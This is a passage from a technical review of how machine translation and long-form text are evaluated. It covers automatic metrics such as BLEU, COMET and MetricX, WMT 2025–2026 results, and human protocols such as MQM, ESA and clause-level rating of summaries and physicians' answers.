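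Those are system-level correlations, in which each point is one translation system, with its BLEU score over the test set and its average human rating. In a segment-level correlation, each point is one translated sentence or short passage. Banerjee and Lavie reported both for METEOR. Its system-level correlation was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU on the same data, but its best correlation on sentences was 0.403. Squaring METEOR's correlations shows that it accounted for 93% of the variation in human ratings across systems and 16% across sentences.

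Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose system A's translations score 2 points higher than B's on average, and the difference on single sentences has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, A scores higher on only 54% of sentences. Over 1,000 independent sentences, the standard deviation of the average difference shrinks to about 0.6 points, and A's average is higher 99.9% of the time. A developer can use such a metric to decide which system to release, but it is nearly useless for picking out the translations that need a human check.

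Averaging removes only random errors. If a metric undervalues everything that one system writes, a larger test set makes the wrong result look more certain. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for better translation. They cited a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation in which the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. In their second example, BLEU badly underrated Systran, which used hand-written rules, compared with statistical systems. Statistical systems learned their phrasing from example translations, so they were more likely to match the reference's exact words.

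One or two extreme systems can also produce a high system-level correlation. Suppose five good systems have human ratings of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and metric scores of 31, 33, 32, 33 and 31. The correlation is exactly zero. Add one terrible system with a human rating of 50 and a metric score of 15, and the correlation becomes 0.99, although the metric still cannot rank the good systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that this happens with real evaluation data, where outlying systems often led to false confidence in a metric. In the original BLEU test, the best program scored 0.093 and the weaker human translator 0.193, so much of its 0.99 correlation may reflect the gap between programs and people.

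Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with metrics such as chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words, and YiSi-1, which compares word meanings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly competitions supply most of this field's data, moved to judging metrics by how well they rank systems. From 2021 to 2023, its organisers counted how often a metric ranked two systems in the same order as human raters did. They have since refined this measure to account for statistical certainty.

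### Metrics trained on human ratings

A language model can represent each word in context as an embedding, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. BERTScore and YiSi-1, which don't learn from human ratings, compare embeddings to match words in the output to words in the reference. An output that uses "administer" where the reference has "give" can therefore get most of the credit for that word.

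COMET-22, a version of the learned metric COMET, predicts a quality score from embeddings of the source text, the translation and the reference, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). Its developers trained it mainly on direct assessments from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019. COMETKiwi does the same without a reference. Google's newer MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), was trained first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of these and MQM scores. Each training example is labelled with its kind of score, because the two kinds measure quality differently. A 2021 re-rating of WMT 2020 systems had already changed the human standard for such metrics.

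xCOMET combines local and holistic scoring. Its training teaches it to mark MQM error spans and to give the whole segment a score, so a developer can see which words may have caused a low number. The larger of its two versions has 10.7 billion parameters. But a good score and good marks are separate achievements, and each needs its own test.

### Segment and system scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 campaign covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each. The human standard for most pairs was Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which an annotator marks errors and then rates the whole segment from 0 to 100. For two pairs it was MQM, which generally subtracts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

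The table gives averages for the 14 pairs that had references. The system figure compares how confidently the metric and the annotators place one system above another. The segment figure is how often the metric and the annotators agree on which of two translations of the same passage is better, or agree that they are tied.

| Scorer | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
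| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 with references | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Control that reads only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Average token likelihood (UvA-MT) | 0.466 | 0.464 |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems best but was among the weaker scorers on segments, where simple comparisons with the reference beat every trained metric. One control reads only the source, so it gives all translations of a passage the same score and can be right only where the annotator also gave a tie. Its score suggests that ties made up about a fifth of the pairs, in which case tossing a coin for each pair would score about 0.40. By that standard, even 0.558 is a modest result. The control that reads only the translation cannot check accuracy, yet it scored slightly higher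 than GPT-4.1 on segments.

UvA-MT tests the idea that good text is probable text. Its developers tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to give better translations higher likelihood, then scored each translation by its average token likelihood. At the system level, it did worse than the control that does not use the translation. The same model had also taken part in the translation competition, so the translations it scored included its own.

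Lavie and colleagues had expected the trained metrics to do best, as in recent years, and do not fully explain why they did not. The texts were harder and longer than before, and the translations varied more in quality. Replacing the system measure with a plain count of agreements changed almost nothing. Part of the reason is that some developers train their translation systems to score well on COMET or its relatives, which makes those metrics unreliable for evaluating those systems. When the organisers left out systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's system figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, while chrF's barely moved.

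Metrics that depend on a reference also do worse when the reference is bad. In three language pairs, annotators ranked the professional reference only in the middle of the field. The system figures of BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and two similar metrics were 0.14 to 0.16 lower in these pairs than in pairs with excellent references, while those of several prompted models were up to 0.20 higher. The languages also differ, so reference quality may not explain all of these differences.

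The metrics also missed some complete failures. Several systems that should have written Serbian in Cyrillic used the Latin alphabet, and annotators scored such output below 10. Lavie and colleagues used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure how well each scorer detected these failures at its best cut-off. A second human annotator reached 86%, Claude 4 73% and chrF 17%.

They also worked out how large a gap between two systems has to be to count as significant. A BLEU difference of 0.87 points on the 100-point scale gives 80% confidence that the difference is statistically significant by BLEU's own measure, but it takes a difference of 3.0 points to give the same confidence that human ratings will differ significantly. A gain of 1.5 points may well be a real improvement in BLEU that no annotator would notice.

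Prompted models pulled ahead on segments in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the official results for the eight language pairs to which WMT gave priority:

| Scorer | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash with a prompt | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BLEU on word pieces (spBLEU) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
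| xCOMET, larger version | 0.822 | 0.540 |

The segment figures are on a different scale from those of 2025, so the rise from 0.558 to 0.736 does not measure progress. The new figures are correlations between the metric's and the annotator's score differences for pairs of translations. The order of the scorers also changed. Better models are the obvious explanation, but WMT (2026) also changed the languages and the annotation method, and replaced independent human references with post-edited machine translations or synthetic ones. Any of these changes could have hurt the metrics that rely on references.

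Tencent also tested its own tool, TransRubric, which makes a model list each error with its type and severity before giving a score out of 100. With the same Gemini model, agreement was 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems, so listing the errors hardly improved agreement, and the list is mainly useful because developers can read it.

### Finding the errors

Metrics are much weaker at locating errors than at ranking systems. In the 2025 campaign's second task, participants had to mark the same characters as the annotator and label each error minor or major. They received half credit for marking the right place with the wrong severity. Google's GemSpanEval, a Gemma model trained on several years of MQM annotations, came first with an average F1 of 13.5%. The larger xCOMET model reached 12.6%. A second human annotator averaged 47.5% across the 14 language pairs where one was available.

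That human average covers very different cases:

| Translation | Best automatic F1 | Second annotator's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 35% | 93% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 21% | 78% |
| Czech to German | 15% | 35% |
| English to Czech | 11% | 18% |
| English to Japanese | 10% | 12% |
| English to Chinese | 9% | 12% |

Many of the Maasai translations were wrong from start to finish, and two annotators who each mark a whole passage agree perfectly. The Arabic figures have a similar cause, since many systems wrote in standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Good translations contain a few small errors, and annotators agree less about those. From Czech to German, the second annotator matched the first more than twice as well as the best program did, but from English to Japanese or Chinese, the annotator and the program were nearly level. It makes little sense to call 10%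 a failure of the program when a person gets only 12%. For Arabic and Maasai, though, the programs missed errors that two people found independently.

The winner also depended on the aggregation rule. The figures above pool all characters before computing F1, so long errors count for more. When the organisers computed F1 for each segment and took the mean, an entry called AIP, which used OpenAI's reasoning models, rose from 11.6% to 30.3%, while GemSpanEval stayed at 13.5%. A mean over segments can give a high score to a scorer that misses most errors. If nine segments out of ten are clean, and an unmarked clean segment counts as perfect, a program that never marks anything gets a mean of 90% but a pooled F1 of zero. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses pooled figures for its own tests of error detection.

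AIP allowed zero-length marks so that its models could show where something was missing. Such a mark would show a reader where the velmorin warning is missing, but it adds nothing to a score that counts marked characters.

The gap between models and people is smaller on older and easier material. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested four models on MQM annotations from WMT 2023. Two rounds of human annotation overlapped with an F1 of 0.51, while the models scored 0.39 to 0.44 when compared with the human rounds. The models did worst on rare kinds of error. For text that was not a translation at all, human agreement was 0.17 and every model scored zero.

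WMT put error detection first among its tasks for 2026 and added a simpler task of deciding only whether a segment is free of errors and could be released without a human check. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 error spans that people marked in the output of 48 translation systems, with about half marked as major. The spans aren't labeled by category, so a metric trained on them can learn where errors are and how serious they are, but not whether they are errors of grammar or meaning.

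### Whose opinion, and for what reason

Correlating a metric with human ratings treats those ratings as the truth. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that under ESA, WMT compares systems by the annotator's overall score and ignores the marked errors. If an annotator marks a major error but still gives the segment 90, a metric agrees best with the annotator's score by also giving about 90.

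Individual raters are also unreliable. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each rated 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the averages of the revised scores became the standard. The typical annotator agreed with the standard on which of two translations of the same text was better only 55% of the time, even though the standard was based on the annotators' own ratings. TransRubric agreed with it 60% of the time. Tencent also presents TransRubric as more stable, because ten repeated runs varied by only 3 points. But repeated runs of one tool share the same systematic errors, so their consistency does not make the scores more accurate than those of ten different people.

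A metric's agreement with human raters also does not show what caused it. The 2025 control that read only the translation must have relied on fluency or other surface features, which often accompany accuracy. It could not have detected "after breakfast" where the source has "before breakfast". Such shortcuts matter more as translations improve. The AI company Cohere had people annotate one strong translation system's output on two test sets, and *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that the WMT 2024 set is nearly solved for widely spoken languages. Real errors there are now so rare that differences in xCOMET scores come more from the metric's bias towards certain words than from those errors.

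## Translators marking errors or giving one score

The human scores that metrics try to match depend on what the raters have to do. From 2017, WMT's official method was direct assessment, a single rating from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so WMT subtracted each rater's average from their scores and divided by their standard deviation, then averaged the results for each translation system. The method is quick and needs no special training. WMT had a tight budget, so it relied on researchers and paid online crowd workers.

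By 2020 the best machine translations were so good that such ratings might no longer distinguish them. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues argued that every score rests implicitly on a list of errors and other imperfections, so evaluators should write the list down and calculate the score from it. They had professional translators re-rate translations from the 2020 competition by marking errors.

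### From marks to an MQM score

Their method was a version of MQM, which two European research projects had developed between 2012 and 2018. An annotator reads the translation beside its source, one segment at a time but with the whole document in view. For each error, the annotator highlights the words and picks a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does neither. Annotators can also mark a personal preference as neutral, which doesn't lower the translation's score.

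| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (too garbled to separate the errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst five if there are more, so a segment's penalty ranges from 0 to 25. A segment's score is its average penalty across annotators, and a system's score is the average across segments, so lower scores are better.

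Suppose a German source tells a nurse to give a tablet before breakfast with some water, and a system writes:

> The nurse must give the tablet after the breakfast , with some water.

One annotator marks "after" as a major mistranslation (5), the "the" before "breakfast" as a minor grammar error (1) and the space before the comma as a minor punctuation error (0.1), for a total of 6.1. A second annotator misses the grammar error and gives 5.1. A third marks only "after" and gives 5. The segment's score is the mean, 5.4. The length of a marked span doesn't affect the score. Annotators can also mark untranslated words in the source, so a translator who dropped a warning would be penalized for it.

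Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 by trying values from 1 to 10 and checking how stable the ranking of systems was when they resampled the data. Five gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing between systems, so the weight is not an estimate of harm. They also dropped the "critical" severity that many MQM schemes include, because what counts as critical depends on the use. If the two long velmorin answers were translations and annotators marked every error as major, the answer with the lethal dose would lose 5 points and the one with three wrong dates would lose 15, so the dangerous answer would score better. The MQM standard recommends weights of 10 for major errors and 100 for critical ones, which would reverse the result if annotators marked the lethal dose as critical.

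### Professionals and crowd workers on the same texts

The study covered 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English, with ten translations of each. People produced three of the German translations and two of the English ones. For each language pair, six professional translators annotated the translations with MQM, three per segment. Six other professionals gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, again three per segment. Crowd workers used the same scale but gave one score per segment. WMT's own scores were a fourth set.

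Every professional rated all ten translations of each document they received, so a strict annotator affected all systems alike. This was necessary because, for Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest of the six MQM annotators gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient gave 3.50.

The table shows where each protocol ranked the human translations and the machine system that did best under MQM.

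| Translation | WMT scores | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German: human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German: Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English: human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English: human B | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| English: VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

WMT's scores ranked one human translation last in each language pair, while MQM ranked all five human translations at the top. The German one, human P, was a paraphrase, for which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues take its low rank as evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations. That explanation fits WMT's result poorly, because WMT's German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and the actual crowd workers ranked human P fifth.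 For Chinese to English, WMT's raters compared each translation with an English reference rather than the Chinese source, so a correct translation in different words could lose points.

Crowd workers and professionals both used the 0-to-6 scale, so it offers the cleanest test of expertise. Human P ranked fifth with the crowd and third with the professionals, while the English human B rose from seventh to second. The professionals also separated the systems more clearly. Their averages for the German translations ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. The professionals gave three times as many ratings, but each system had well over a thousand segments, so the extra ratings should affect the averages less than the raters' skill does.

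Switching from a single score by professionals to MQM, by contrast, hardly changed the ranking. Two neighbouring German systems swapped places, and a tie between two English ones disappeared. Freitag and colleagues say that MQM makes the gap between people and machines more visible, but most of the apparent increase comes from its wider scale. On the German texts, the gap between the lowest-rated human translation and the best machine one was 59% of the spread among the machine systems with single scores and 63% with MQM. On the English texts, it was 186% and 172%. Most of the apparent advantage of error marking therefore comes from the raters' expertise.

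For single segments, however, the rank correlation between the professionals' scores and MQM was only about 0.5. Part of that disagreement is ordinary noise between two groups of raters, but the study cannot show how much.

The marks revealed differences that the single scores could not. From English to German, the machine systems lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as human translators A and B, but fewer than half as many to additions, because people sometimes add words that the source doesn't support. Tohoku's system was average in fluency and outstanding in accuracy, while eTranslation was nearly the reverse. A developer who saw only their single scores, 3.95 and 3.68, would not know that the two systems needed different repairs. The weights also mattered, since punctuation made up a fifth of all marks on the German texts but under 2% of the machine systems' penalty points.

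Marking errors in this detail requires many ratings. By the study's estimate, reproducing the full ranking of systems with a rank correlation of 0.9 takes about 950 segment ratings per system from English to German and 3,720 from Chinese to English. Evaluators need fewer ratings if they take three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than if they rate longer stretches of a few documents.

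### Marking errors and then giving a score

Many languages have few or no trained MQM annotators. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Error Span Annotation* that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times as much as a direct assessment, and they proposed ESA as a compromise. ESA keeps MQM's major and minor marks, drops the error categories, and has a "missing" tag for omissions. Annotators give an overall score with their marks still in view, and that score determines how systems rank.

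The ESA study used 13 English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, one of them human, with 207 segments each. Eight bilingual speakers annotated the translations in one ESA campaign, and ten translators did so in a second. Ten experienced MQM annotators marked the same texts using MQM. Some annotators repeated their work two months later.

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per paragraph | 34 s | 49 s |
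| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's original MQM ratings | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Agreement between two groups (Pearson correlation) | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Agreement between two groups (rank correlation) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Same annotators two months later (Pearson correlation) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same annotators two months later (rank correlation) | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators, so given these times, an ESA segment costs roughly a third as much as an MQM segment. ESA ranked systems as well as the new MQM campaign did, with each matching WMT's original MQM ratings on 74 of 78 system pairs. Direct assessment did worse. It put the human translation in the second group of systems, whereas the original ratings put it alone at the top.

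The agreement figures are weaker evidence. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA was higher on every measure, but by rank correlation the MQM annotators agreed more closely with their own earlier work. The comparison between groups also gives ESA an advantage, because its two campaigns used the same software, while the MQM figure compares the new campaign with WMT's original one, which used different software and showed the texts in a different order. WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new ones marked 0.53. Even the two ESA groups differed, marking 0.45 and 1.00. The number of errors marked evidently depends a good deal on the annotator, and when the MQM annotators repeated their own work, only 29% of the errors overlapped.

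### Two translations side by side

When different people use each protocol, a difference in results could come from either the protocol or the people. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professionals rate each translation under three protocols. The first was ordinary MQM. In the second, side-by-side MQM, the annotator sees two translations of the same source and marks the errors in both. In the third, the annotator sees the same pair and only chooses which is better, on a five-point scale from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other.

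One example is a news item about tourism in Singapore. The first translation loses 6 points in total for "new crown epidemic", a word-for-word rendering of the Chinese name for the coronavirus, and an awkward "Return to". The second loses 3 points for three minor errors. A reader who sees both versions would almost certainly notice that "new crown" is wrong.

The data came from WMT 2023, with ten systems arranged in five pairs for each language direction. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, rose most for side-by-side MQM:

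| | MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation, compared with MQM | 100% | about 120% | about 40% |

Annotators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, an annotator using ordinary MQM marked the same span in both only 27% of the time, compared with 67% in the side-by-side setting. Some of that gain was to be expected, because copying a mark from one column to the other is easy, but consistency also rose to 47% between translations that had never appeared together. Under ordinary MQM, annotators had therefore been penalizing some systems for errors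 they left unmarked in others, which also helps explain why the method produced so few ties.

The annotators also shifted their attention toward accuracy errors. On the Chinese-to-English texts, they marked about a quarter fewer errors in total, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. They had earlier filed some of these under style or terminology. Song and colleagues checked 50 segments from one system by hand and found many accuracy errors that ordinary MQM had missed.

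The preference votes did nearly as well for choosing between systems, at a fraction of the cost. All three protocols ranked the two systems the same way in each of the five Chinese-to-English pairs. They disagreed on one English-to-German pair, for which the preference votes showed no significant difference.

The design also separates the effect of seeing two translations from the effect of listing errors. Ordinary and side-by-side MQM differ only in what the annotator sees, and they produced the same verdict on two segments (one better, or a tie) 63.5% of the time. Verdicts from side-by-side MQM and preference, which differ only in the task, matched 62.8% of the time. Showing a second translation changed the verdicts about as much as dropping the error list did, but the annotators did the ordinary MQM work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so experience may account for part of the change.

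### Correcting earlier marks

If annotators miss errors on a first reading, a second reading should find some of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professionals a document that already had MQM marks and let them delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the same annotator, another professional or a program, and the annotators did not know which. The texts were again WMT 2023 news.

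| Source of the earlier marks (English to German) | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 10% | 6% | 83% | 41% |
| Another annotator | 21% | 12% | 67% | 55% |
| A program | 25% | 28% | 48% | 202% |

All figures are percentages of the earlier marks. Annotators kept most of their earlier marks but added four new errors for every ten they had already marked, so their first lists had been far from complete even by their own standards. The programs, which used GPT-4 and an early Gemini model, had found fewer than half as many errors as people did on a first reading, which explains the many additions in the last row.

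Agreement between separate groups of annotators also improved. For English to German, the overlap between their marks, measured by character-level F1, rose from 0.32 after one reading to 0.39 when both groups worked from earlier marks. Longer lists of marks overlap more by chance, which may explain some of the increase, but the groups also agreed more often on which translation was better, 66% of the time instead of 57%. The overlap is still only moderate, as it is in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*.

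Annotators who are shown existing error marks may accept them without checking. To measure this, Riley and colleagues took one document per language pair and added false marks, labelling random one- or two-token spans as major errors. Annotators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translation and 25% in English-to-German. A few people raised the English-to-German average considerably; one kept 79% of the false marks, while the median annotator kept 13.5%. An evaluator could screen out such annotators by testing them with a few false marks before the real work starts.

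Annotators took slightly less time when they started from a program's error marks than when they started from nothing, and their marks were generally closer to the re-annotated human marks. This is the cheapest of the improvements, but Riley and colleagues tried it only with experienced professionals and reasonably good programs.

### Overall ratings as unwritten error lists

In ESA, the same annotator marks errors and gives an overall score, so we can directly test whether every rating rests on a list of errors. Kocmi and colleagues found that the marks best predicted the score when a major error had a penalty weight of 4.8 and a minor error 1, almost exactly the ratio that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for a different reason. But the correlation between the number of major errors and the score was only −0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in scores. These annotators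 had also just marked errors, so they probably thought about errors more than someone who only gives a score.

Part of the remainder comes from faults that annotators noticed but did not mark. To check attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the damage in 56% of cases, but scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86%. Their overall scores also correlated better with WMT's original MQM penalties than their marks did, with rank correlations of 0.23 against 0.17 in one group and 0.25 against 0.24 in the other. Those penalties are themselves based on a list of errors, so the advantage probably does not come from qualities that such lists leave out. It fits the idea that raters have an implicit list of errors, and suggests that this list is more complete than the written one.

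Style is harder to record as a list of errors. MQM has a category for awkward phrasing, which made up 15% of the marks on the German texts in the 2021 study, but it works best when an annotator can point to the awkward words. If a translation is correct but stiff throughout, one minor mark over the whole segment deducts 1 point, the same as a misspelt word. The ESA tutorial tells annotators to mark nothing in an accurate but unnatural translation and to score it at about 70. A translation with one minor error gets 80, so general stiffness lowers the score more than a small mistake does, even though it isn't marked. In RATE, a newer protocol that *Beyond Prompts* describes, annotators score accuracy and fluency separately, but the overall score is still derived from the severity of the marks.

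Error penalties also grow with length. If a passage with two major errors appears twice in a row, the penalty doubles from 10 to 20 although the quality is the same. All systems translate the same source, so this doesn't favour any of them within a segment, but long segments weigh more heavily in the average. The limit of five errors reduces this effect, but it also gives a long paragraph with five major errors the same 25 points as one with fifteen. Dividing by length would not reproduce human judgement either. In the ESA data, the overall score correlated more strongly with the number of major errors than with the number per unit of length (−0.37). People seem to penalise a text for both the number and the density of its major errors.

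So the claim holds for mistakes, which a careful annotator could in principle mark one by one, but not for qualities of the passage as a whole. Collecting both marks and a score covers more than collecting either alone.

### The protocol that WMT uses now

WMT made ESA its main protocol in 2024. According to WMT (2026), the standard for human evaluation in 2026 is contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of a document side by side. The annotator marks the errors in each translation and scores it in steps of five points, with a description for each score band. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means that the text needs only light proofreading.

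Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, compared showing professional translators three translations at once with showing them one, using 97 English-to-Japanese segments and ten translations, one of them human. Showing three cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. Annotators marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so the protocol's advantages are speed and more consistent scores. Appearing beside a strong translation lowers a translation's score by about half a point on average, and grouping translations at random spreads that effect over all systems.

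The choice depends as much on budget and available annotators as on accuracy. WMT's 2026 languages include Northern Sámi and Ligurian, for which trained MQM annotators would be very hard to find. Contrastive ESA also gives absolute scores, unlike preference votes, so the organisers can average them without a statistical model to correct for which systems were compared with each other. However, they lose MQM's error categories and, usually, a second annotator's judgement. *In the Blind* reports more than one annotation for only 19% of the translated segments in the 2026 release. Two annotators typically differ by 17 points, so a single segment's score is a rough guide at best.

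The human translation in the Japanese test ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at once, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, a specialised translation system. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues could treat a human translation in last place as a sign of bad rating. With current systems, a ranking that puts a machine above a professional may be correct, so evaluators have lost a convenient way to check their raters.

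## Long answers and summaries rated whole or in parts

Someone who rates a translation can compare each sentence with a sentence in the source. The sentences in a summary of a 5,000-word story or an answer to a patient's question have no such match, so raters have to search a long document or rely on what they know. In two experiments, one on summaries and one on medical answers, people rated the same long texts as wholes and in parts.

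### Summaries judged clause by clause

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found only 44 in which people had rated such summaries. In 37 of these, people rated the whole summary, and in six they rated its parts. None of the papers justified the choice. The researchers then tried both methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories (from SQuALITY) and biomedical articles (from PubMed), some written by people and the rest by models of the time. Annotators judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary says.

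Krishna and colleagues produced the local scores by splitting sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three freelancers marked each clause as supported or not, and a summary's score was the share of supported clauses. For the holistic scores, three annotators each gave every summary one rating, from 1 to 100 for SQuALITY and on a short scale for PubMed. The table shows the average standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary, in points out of 100.

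| Collection | Whole summaries | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Averaging alone produces part of this drop. If an annotator marks 10% of clauses wrongly at random, the score of a 25-clause summary varies by only 6 points, because most of the mistakes cancel out. This is a benefit, but scores with a small spread can still be uninformative. Annotators who gave every summary 80 would have no spread at all. Krishna and colleagues also correlated the human scores with automatic metrics, a comparison that does not depend on how much of the scale annotators use. On PubMed, disagreement between annotators made these correlations uncertain by 0.15 on average with clause scores and by 0.35 with whole ratings. The clause scores were therefore more informative, although different people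 gave the whole ratings for PubMed, and those for SQuALITY came from an earlier study.

Whole-summary and part-by-part ratings both put human-written summaries first and ranked the two models in the same order on SQuALITY, and on PubMed when the models could not copy long phrases. Without that restriction on PubMed, LongT5's summaries scored higher than human-written ones because the model copied so much of its text from the articles. Each comparison had only three sources of summaries, so the matching order is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable.

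Marking clauses is slow. In a related test, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 17 minutes for a summary of 25 clauses. Krishna and colleagues used their data to estimate the effect of having each annotator judge only half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking, meaning that 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries kept their order. The spread between annotators rose by 30–40%. But each annotator got a different random half, so three annotators together still covered about seven clauses in eight, while a single annotator would miss half.

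### Physicians rating answers to patients

In *LONGQAEVAL* (also called CQA-Eval), Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the advantage of rating small units extends to medical answers and to qualities other than factual accuracy. For each of 100 questions that patients had asked on a health platform, they collected one answer each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group rated 150 answers. Every physician rated the same answers both as wholes and by sentence, and the order varied. For the sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. They judged whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks.

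The team reduced all ratings to three levels (agree, neutral and disagree) and measured agreement on single sentences. They also combined each physician's sentence ratings into a pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, passed on relevance if any sentence was relevant, and passed on risks if any sentence was about risks.

| Agreement between physicians | Whole answers | Single sentences | Sentences combined into pass or fail |
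|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

These figures are values of Randolph's kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it removes the agreement expected by chance, but it assumes that raters who guess use all *k* categories equally often:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

On a three-level scale, 0.74 means that two physicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, and 0.90 means 93%.

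Rating whole answers took 239 seconds on average, and rating the sentences took 460. The physicians found the sentence task harder and more mentally demanding, but they also felt more successful at it and less frustrated. Their confidence was nearly the same for both. One called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they still had to consider the context, while another preferred them because they allowed more depth.

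To save time, Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences per answer. Scores from three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores from six. Compared with ratings of whole answers, physicians' three-sentence scores varied less on correctness and risks but slightly more on relevance. The three sentences are among the six, which inflates the correlation. The two scores would correlate at about 0.7 even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated to each other.

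Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling is also risky when errors are rare. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer gives a lethal dose, a random sample of six sentences misses it 25% of the time, and a sample of three misses it 62.5%. Three sentences per answer may be enough to compare two systems over hundreds of answers, but not to approve a particular answer.

### Qualities of sentences and qualities of answers

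Bologna and colleagues explain their results by whether a quality can be judged from one sentence or needs more of the answer. A physician can usually check a sentence's correctness against medical knowledge without the rest of the answer. Relevance depends on how several sentences together address the question. To judge whether an answer communicates the risks, a physician has to consider what it should have mentioned. Neither a person nor a model can find such omissions by checking sentences or claims one at a time.

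One of the patients asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. In one sentence of the answer, the physician correctly says that the drug treats severe acne that other treatments have not helped. The relevance of that sentence is debatable, because it answers neither part of the question but helps to explain what the drug is if it isn't an antibiotic. Someone who rates the whole answer does not have to decide whether the sentence is relevant.

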